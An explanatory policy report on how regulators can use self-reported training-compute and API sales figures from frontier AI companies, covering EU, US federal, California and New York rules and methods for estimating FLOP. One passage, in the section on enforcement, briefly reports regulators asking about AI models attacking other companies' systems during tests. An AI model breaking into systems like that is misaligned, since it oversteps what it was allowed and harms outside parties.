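# Self-reported compute and API sales data as evidence for overseeing frontier AI companies

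## What would a company report, and what would a regulator do with it?

Self-reported compute data are figures that an AI company gives a government about how much computing power it used to build or run its models. API sales data are figures about its sales of access to those models. The company supplies both sets of figures, and the recipient has not checked them. The reports come from frontier AI providers, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators are interested in compute because it is a single number that a company can estimate before the model exists. They are interested in sales data because these give some idea of how far a model has spread and who is paying for it.

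### Two reports from one company

Larkfield, an invented provider, trains a new model in the spring. A model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Companies train models on GPUs, which are chips that perform many calculations at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Larkfield is at the small end, running 10,000 chips for sixteen weeks.

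Larkfield used about 27 million GPU-hours for training, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. GPU-hours are a poor unit for comparing companies, because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one. Regulators therefore use training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. If Larkfield's chips are A100s, its GPU-hours equal about 160,000 chip-weeks, and it would report about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true count would be lower, because real chips fall short of their rated speed.

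Once the model exists, Larkfield sells the use of it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and business customers usually buy it through an API, an interface through which their own software sends requests to the model. An insurer might build a customer-service chatbot this way without holding a copy of the model. Larkfield bills by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. If it charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (both prices are invented), a single question from a policyholder might be billed as follows. The question and the relevant documents attached to it come to 2,000 input tokens. The model generates 1,400 tokens of intermediate reasoning and a 600-token answer, and Larkfield bills both as output, so the insurer owes 3.6 cents in total.

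Larkfield can know this without building anything new. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looked at four large vendors of model access and found that all of them already record the number of input, output and, where relevant, reasoning tokens for every request. They use these records for billing and keep them in their logs. A company can use them to draw up a transaction record for each sale, giving the buyer, product, quantity, price and date. The monthly report gives the totals of these transactions. For June, Larkfield reports 40,000 customers, 6 trillion input tokens, 3 trillion output tokens and $63 million in revenue.

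The compute figures probably exist already too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that frontier companies are likely to track compute closely, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead, but that sorting it by use is harder. Sorting matters because Larkfield's two reports both miss the company's internal use of its model. Its engineers run the model all day to write code and plan experiments. This is inference, so the training total excludes it, and nobody pays for it, so it doesn't appear in the sales data.

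### Four uses

The least demanding use of such reports is deciding which companies a law covers. Legislators set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin (10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act, for example), and the regulator only needs to know whether a model exceeds it. Larkfield's figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and its model would still be above the EU threshold.

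Heim and Koessler (2024) defended this use of compute but argued against using it for much else. More training compute tends to go with fewer errors in predicting data, fewer errors with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute is only a rough indicator of risk. They concluded that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, and that tests of the model itself should settle most of what the company must then do. More generally, they thought that cruder measures should have less burdensome and less definitive consequences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

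This kind of filter works with bad data only when a company's reported compute is far from the threshold. If a company reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an error of about ten percent could change which side of the threshold it falls on, so the regulator would need figures as accurate as those for any of the harder uses below.

Regulators can also use reports to follow trends, but only if companies all count compute the same way and keep doing so each year. If every provider always leaves out a fifth of its compute, the reported growth rate is still correct, but it becomes wrong if a company changes what it counts. For example, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could honestly report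 either figure. But if Larkfield leaves out the repeats one year and includes them the next, its reports will show 50 percent growth even if its actual compute use stayed the same.

To interpret trends, a regulator also needs the totals broken down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how a company divides its compute between training, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. If internal inference grows relative to customer use, AI could be taking over more of the company's own research, whereas growth in both might only mean that the business is growing. For sales data, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, list figures that governments could request. Total inference volume would give a coarse picture of how widely people use AI. Volume by industry might reveal that a critical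 sector relies heavily on one or two models, and volume by region would let economists compare AI use with local economic outcomes. Stein and colleagues add that the industry and regional figures are commercially sensitive because they show competitors gaps in the market. Larkfield's June report gives four totals, so it would support only the coarse picture.

Suppose next that the regulator wants to use the report to find things worth investigating. One of Larkfield's customers spent $2,000 in May and $400,000 in June. The regulator could not see that jump in a revenue total of $63 million, so it needs figures for individual customers, soon enough to act on them. Each figure must also be roughly right. Random errors across 40,000 accounts mostly cancel out in a total, but a misplaced decimal point in one account creates a false alarm or hides a real jump. False alarms are tolerable because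 they lead only to an inquiry, which may find that the customer simply launched a popular product. Missed cases are worse, and the regulator will not know how many there are.

Compute records can raise alerts of the same sort. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which deals with the firms that rent out chips, proposes "compute accounting", an estimate of how much compute a customer used on a given cluster. No single job there can have used more than that total, so a customer who used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a cluster in a year did not carry out a 10²⁵ FLOP training run there. The estimate does not show what the compute was used for, however. A customer who used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have carried out such a run or may have been serving a chatbot, and somebody has to ask which it was.

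Proving compliance is by far the hardest use, because the regulator has to rule out violations. Suppose a rule forbids any undeclared training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Larkfield owns 30,000 chips. Over the sixteen weeks of its training run, they could supply 480,000 chip-weeks. Larkfield declares 160,000 for training and 240,000 for serving customers. That leaves 80,000 chip-weeks, which at the A100's rated speed is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. Larkfield may say that the chips were idle, broken, or busy with small experiments, and this may well be true, but the report cannot show it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator could rule out a forbidden run. The operator has each declared use verified, for instance by re-running parts of the work, until the capacity left unverified is too small for a violation. The repeated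 calculations are a serious problem here, because a gap of half the declared figure is as large as the violation the regulator is looking for.

Data can prove compliance only if they are complete and someone other than the company has checked them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. Audits at the lower levels rely more on what the company provides, and only an audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. An unchecked self-report provides less assurance than even the lowest level. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which approaches the subject from international security, similarly holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, although it accepts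 self-reporting as one place to begin.

### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is a false report. Larkfield might report 8 × 10²⁴ instead of 3 × 10²⁵ to stay under the threshold, or an employee might make the same error by accident. Catching this requires checking the report against evidence that the company does not control, but little verification of this kind exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared compute rules across three jurisdictions and found that all of them relied on companies' own figures. None had an independent technical way to establish that a reported total was accurate or that a company had disclosed all the relevant training runs.

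A report can also be accurate and measure the wrong thing. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for DeepSeek-V3, a model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of a more powerful model, R1, and that the $6 million excludes the compute used to train R1. The figure may be correct for what it covers, and an auditor could confirm it, but few regulators would want a figure that leaves out R1.

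More recent evidence suggests that this failure is the more serious one for compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them far less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of those models even if every reported figure were honest. Kaplan mainly criticized a different measure, pre-training loss, which records how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and its o3 has 0.902, yet on Anthropic's internal capability index o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have applied to the weaker model first, because later stages of training can add a great deal of capability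 that a measure of the first stage misses. Kaplan has an interest in which limits the industry adopts, but the comparison does not depend on his motives.

The remaining failure is that a report is sound and nobody uses it. Larkfield files its customer entries on time, including the jump from $2,000 to $400,000, and no one at the agency opens the file. Stein and colleagues treat this as a staffing problem, because someone has to choose an informative figure, request it, analyse it and judge whether it was worth requesting. They also note that incident reporting in healthcare works best where standard corrective actions follow a report. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether reports are being used, since the rule is in force and companies are filing either way. Fixing the other two failures first doesn't help. Casper and colleagues want itemised accounts, with an explanation for each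 estimate and each exemption, so that government offices can spot problems and follow industry spending. That is a sensible answer to the DeepSeek problem, but it also gives the agency much more to read.

Unused reports would do limited harm if the regulator kept doing its own analysis, such as testing models or comparing prices. The worry is that collecting reports will displace this analysis, which could have shown whether the reports were any good. US federal procurement provides a test case. The General Services Administration, which runs the government's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, let contractors report what government buyers paid instead of disclosing their commercial prices.

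## What must AI companies report today?

The European Union is the main jurisdiction that requires frontier AI providers to tell a regulator how much compute went into a model. The United States introduced a similar requirement in 2023 through Executive Order 14110 but dropped it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both contain a compute threshold, but companies use it only to determine whether the law applies to them. They do not have to report their compute figures to anyone.

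| Rule | Whom it covers | Compute figures due | Other reports to government | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimate of training compute, to the European Commission within two weeks | Serious incidents; technical documentation on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Executive Order 14110 (ended January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; owners of very large computing clusters | Training activity and cluster capacity, to the Commerce Department | Safety test results; protection of the model against theft | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both |
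| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | None | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies | None | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

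### The two-week notice

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". This places it in the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report when a model passes the compute threshold. The provider has two weeks from when the model passes it or when the company knows that it will. The notice must contain enough information to show that the threshold has been or will be passed. The European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets these provisions, and according to PPC Land, a trade news site, the notice should give the estimated amount of compute and explain how it was estimated.

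In practice, the notice period will often begin before training does. According to the guidelines, as PPC Land also reports, companies plan large training runs well ahead and allocate the compute up front, so they can forecast whether a model will pass the threshold. Larkfield's 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the sixth week of its sixteen-week run, but Larkfield could forecast this because it knew how long it had booked the chips for. Its notice would therefore be due within two weeks of settling that plan, perhaps months before training began.

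The Commission would then have a forecast. If Larkfield later extended the run and used twice as much compute, Article 52 itself would not require it to send a corrected figure. This doesn't matter if the only question is whether the model exceeds the threshold, but it makes a collection of such notices a poor source for tracking trends, since some figures would be for planned compute and others for measured compute.

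A company can contest the classification by arguing in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects arguments that the company has not substantiated well enough, so above the threshold the burden of proof is on the company. A company that estimates its model at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold, sends no notice, so the Commission never sees the estimate and cannot tell whether the company counted carefully.

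The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, but it has to learn about the model first. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can alert it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on somebody else's model. An employee might know how long a model trained, which a customer is unlikely to know.

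Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list does not have to include the compute figures that companies report to the Commission, so outside researchers may not be able to use it to compare those figures with their own estimates.

Apart from the notice, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, with an exemption for some open-source models. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the compute used for training, the training time and energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, adds that a provider that does not know its model's energy use can base the figure on the compute used. Measured electricity use would give some evidence of whether a compute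 figure is plausible, but an energy figure derived from the compute figure will agree with it even if both are wrong.

The documentation normally stays with the company until the Commission asks for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation. A provider that counts its compute differently from the guidelines is therefore taking a legal risk without necessarily breaking a rule.

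### A threshold from 2023

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold dates from 2023, and model sizes have changed a lot since. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

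According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, it had still not committed to an update by the following April, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. In September 2026 the published text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

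Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are no longer near the frontier. It would also give the regulator fewer files, which matters if they would otherwise go unread. But the regulator would lose information. By Kaplan's figures, a notice requirement set at 10²⁶ would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Sending a notice is a small burden, however, and the expensive duties come from the classification that follows. A low threshold for notices and a higher one for those duties would keep companies reporting the data at little cost. It would also fit Heim and Koessler's view that crude measures should have mild consequences. The Act uses the same threshold for both, so separating them would probably require new legislation.

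### What the Commission can do with a doubtful figure

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines.

The first of these matters most for a compute figure. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand the technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission doubted Larkfield's figure of 3 × 10²⁵, it could ask for the training logs, the number of chips and the dates of the run. Larkfield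 would still be supplying all of this evidence, but it would be harder to make up than a single total because the details have to agree with one another.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. If June was a typical month, Larkfield's API sales come to about $760 million a year, and its maximum fine would be about $23 million. A fine requires intent or negligence, so careless arithmetic could be enough. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

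The power to run evaluations is more intrusive. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, a provider may have to give access to the model through its API, the source code, the weights (the numbers in the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and potentially every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that the company does not see what the evaluators are testing. It can appoint independent experts, after considering any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, if it finds at first sight that there is an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings open.

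These strong powers let the Commission examine a model independently and in great depth, but they are mainly suited to finding out what the model can do. An evaluator with the weights can measure the model's size and test its behaviour, but neither shows how many operations the chips performed during training. Employee-level access might lead to training records, though the regulation does not list such records among its examples. The Commission therefore depends largely on the company's paperwork for the operation count that determines whether the strictest rules apply.

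The July amendments gave the AI Office the power to conduct on-site inspections only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, inspectors can visit the premises and interview people when the AI Office has exclusive charge of a system, for example because the same company built both the system and its underlying model. For the model itself, the process starts with an information request, followed by an evaluation and then corrective measures.

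In late August 2026, within a month of gaining new powers, the AI Office sent a first set of formal requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's account of the requests does not list training compute among the topics.

By October the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' attacks on other companies during tests (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still listed those questions among the main developments in late November. Both companies had voluntarily briefed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The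 same article reports that the AI Office had taken on 38 more staff.

These priorities are easy to defend, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems is more urgent than a compute estimate that may be ten percent off. The Commission may also be checking notified figures without announcing it, but nothing public from the first months of enforcement shows how it would treat a figure it did not believe.

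### The American duty that lapsed

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone developing a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry and collect information from it.

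The order also required companies to report the location and total capacity of any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 320,000 A100s, the chip Larkfield uses, at their rated speed. Larkfield, with 30,000 chips, would have been far too small for this rule to apply. The European notice to the Commission under Article 52 covers one model at a time and does not include the company's total number of chips. Without that total, a regulator could not have found Larkfield's 80,000 unexplained chip-weeks.

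In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and then to answer its written questions. Quarterly reports would have addressed the problem of outdated forecasts, because companies would have reported a run as planned in one quarter and as completed in a later one. The bureau had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duty and removed the instruction that the proposed rule was meant to carry out.

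### Coverage without a number

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a "frontier developer", which is a company that has trained a model above the threshold or has started to. If the company also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, it must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must cover, among other things, the model's intended uses, the company's risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. It does not have to include the compute used in training.

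Larkfield earns more than $500 million a year, but SB 53 does not cover it because its model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the Californian threshold. In Europe the same model falls into the strictest class. Nobody in California would receive a figure showing how Larkfield concluded that the law did not cover it. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a company that kept improving a model could cross the threshold after releasing it, and the company itself would have to notice.

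*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the idea behind the law. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies are then supposed to verify their claims. The report argues that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and it counts the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the system for years. The verification it describes concerns risks and safety practices, not the prior question of whether a company has crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

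SB 53 addresses companies' internal use of their own models, which compute totals and sales figures both miss. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, but they do not have to say how much they use the models. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and its penalties also cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

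New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, but it has a shorter deadline for incident reports and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Ziosi reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

### Auditors and federal bills

At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments in place of the old reporting duty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI, dates from 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

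An auditor with access to a company's books could compare a compute total with chip purchases and electricity bills. Neither California nor New York requires this comparison, and whether auditors will make it depends on the standards and on the contracts the companies sign. The company picks and pays the auditor, and because the accord is voluntary, a company that drops out faces no statutory fine.

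Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

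The SAFE AI draft would change self-reported data the most, because an on-site evaluator might see the records used to prepare a company's reports. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Sales data

Neither the AI Act nor the statutes in California and New York require a company to report its API sales to a safety regulator. A January 2024 proposal from the US Commerce Department came fairly close. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with dangerous potential. But the proposal covered rented chips, so the reports would not have included customers who only sent requests to another company's finished model.

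The AI Act treats the number of customers as relevant to risk. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider when it designates a model that has not met the compute condition. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Another is the number of registered end-users. If a quarter of Larkfield's 40,000 customers were EU businesses, the presumption would apply to its model.

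Larkfield would not have to tell anyone that it had passed 10,000 business customers. The two-week notice in Article 52 applies only to the condition based on high-impact capabilities, for which compute is the trigger. The 10,000-user criterion is for the Commission to apply, and companies have no duty to report that they have passed it. The Commission could request the information under Article 91, but that article covers information needed to assess compliance. Having 10,000 business customers does not breach anything, so a company might well dispute the request.

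*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling this gap with monthly company reports. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position. Companies that serve a model to many users would send the regulator a simple file with the number of people who used it through a website or app and the number who used it through an API. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model across all the companies offering it. The study concludes that a regulator could not manage without company reports, because download counts and search volumes measure popularity more than use, and survey respondents often do not know which version of a model they are using.

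Under the proposal, companies would report user counts but not tokens, prices, revenue or customer names, which is less than a sales report would contain. That suits its purpose, because Röttger and colleagues are concerned with the gradual effect of a biased model on millions of people and say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. A regulator could not use these counts to find a customer whose use had suddenly jumped. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the AI Act would allow such a reporting duty.

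They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies. They expect the threshold at which reach counts towards systemic risk to be in the millions. Both numbers are guesses, because there is very little public information on how many users each company serves. They suggest collecting the figures for several months before fixing the thresholds or attaching any obligations to them.

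## What does a training-compute figure measure?

A training-compute figure is always an estimate. A company calculates it by multiplying a few quantities that it knows, or thinks it knows, about its chips or its model. The multiplication is simple, but getting the inputs right and deciding which computation to count toward the model are harder. Two careful companies could do identical work and report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

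### Counting by chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time in use × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating in operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips actually reach. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 percent. Chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

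Larkfield's figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, assumes that its chips ran at full rated speed. The total would be 0.6 × 10²⁵ at 20 percent utilisation, 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent and 1.8 × 10²⁵ at 60 percent, so Larkfield cannot tell whether it exceeded the threshold until it measures utilisation.

Peak speed also depends on the number format, because a chip works faster on numbers with fewer digits. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, performs almost 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Using the wrong speed from the data sheet therefore roughly doubles or halves the compute estimate.

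### Counting by parameters

The other method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Only "active" parameters count, because many models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for any one token. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate its compute twentyfold.

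Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is an old model, but few developers have since disclosed enough for a worked example. AI labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

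The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the training texts. Meta used training examples of about 8,000 tokens for most of the run and 131,000 tokens for about 5 percent of it. Erben and colleagues did a more detailed calculation that includes this computation and got 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6 percent from the simple result. The small difference supports using the formula, but both results are calculated from the model's design rather than from records of what the chips did.

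The hardware formula gives a rough cross-check. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At an assumed 40 percent utilisation, they perform 5.6 × 10²³ operations a day and would take 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is plausible, since large runs usually take two to four months. But the run would take 136 days at 20 percent utilisation and 45 days at 60 percent. Utilisation is the least certain input, and even regulators guess at it. In one worked example, the European Commission took a developer's published figure of 370,000 H100-hours and assumed 50 percent utilisation.

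For the 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work that found gaps of up to a factor of two. They recommend that companies report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, but an annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean. The choice can decide whether a model is over the 10²⁵ threshold. For example, estimates of 0.85 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁵, which differ by a factor of 1.4, have a geometric mean of 1.006 × 10²⁵ and a harmonic mean of 0.992 × 10²⁵.

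The two methods can also be less independent than they look. A common measure of utilisation divides the number of tokens a cluster processes per second by the number it could process at peak speed. To calculate that maximum, a company needs the number of operations per token, which it takes from the parameter formula. When the hardware method uses this measure, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. Anyone who checks a report by comparing the two estimates may therefore find that they agree only because both use the same formula.

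### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let companies estimate training compute by any method. The estimate must be accurate, in the company's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and the company must document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this leeway because companies often have to make the estimate before training is complete.

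Suppose Larkfield expects 32 percent utilisation when it plans its run, so it forecasts 0.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Utilisation turns out to be 40 percent, which makes the true total 1.21 × 10²⁵. The margin around the forecast extends to 1.26 × 10²⁵, so Larkfield's estimate was acceptable even though it put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. At the extreme, a company could report slightly less than 10²⁵ for a model that took almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

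A company may not use the margin to take 30 percent off a figure it believes is correct. Once Larkfield has measured 40 percent, it knows its model has passed the threshold and the duty to notify applies. The weak point is that a company might never replace its forecast with a measurement.

If the two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of two, at least one estimate must be outside the permitted 30% error. For example, suppose one method gives 1 × 10²⁵ and the other gives 2 × 10²⁵. The true value must be between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ for the first estimate to be within the margin, and between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10²⁵ for the second, and these ranges do not overlap.

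### Which computation belongs to a model?

Disagreements about what to count can change the total much more than measurement error can. Suppose Larkfield trains a second, smaller model using text generated by its first. Developers call such text synthetic data. They call training one model on a stronger model's output distillation, and the stronger model is the teacher. The amounts in the table are invented and in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

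| Computation | Amount | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training | 0.70 | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| Later training | 0.20 | Count | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.15 | Count | Leave out | Not addressed | Count |
| Discarded versions of the model | 0.30 | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
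| Training the teacher | 1.20 | Leave out | Leave out | Not addressed | Count |
| Total | | 1.05 | 0.90 | At least 0.90 | 2.55 |

The same project is just below the EU threshold under the JRC paper's rule, just above it under the Commission's, and far above it under the rule Casper and colleagues propose.

Erben and colleagues count a computation as training compute if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example of the second condition is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so the search made up more than 99 percent of the computation. The search counts because its results were useful mainly to the version of the system that produced them.

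Ordinary synthetic text fails both conditions, because a company can store it and train a different model on it later. The JRC paper compares it to text written by people, whose production nobody tries to measure in FLOP. The paper also finds no consistent way to count the compute used to generate it. One developer might generate ten answers and keep the best, while another generates a hundred, and the resulting examples could look alike. The paper acknowledges that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission follows the recital, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible.

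The JRC paper and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, both leave out discarded versions of a model. *Measuring Training Compute*, the Forum's paper, excludes them because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. It also leaves out calculations that chips repeat to save memory, since the repeats do not make the model more capable. The Commission exempts those repeats too, along with experiments that produce only lessons for the staff.

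Casper and colleagues think these exemptions invite abuse. Developers often train several versions and release the best, so the rejected versions contribute to the final model. If a low total brings lighter regulation, companies also have a reason to move work into exempt categories. Casper and colleagues would therefore count all the compute a developer uses on a project, except for work that only reduces risks to society, such as tests for national security dangers, so that companies have no reason to cut back on it. They would also exclude the compute behind open models and data that the developer obtained free from others, because their history is often impossible to trace and everyone else can use them too. Erben and colleagues reject any exception for safety training, since methods that make a model safer often make it more capable as well.

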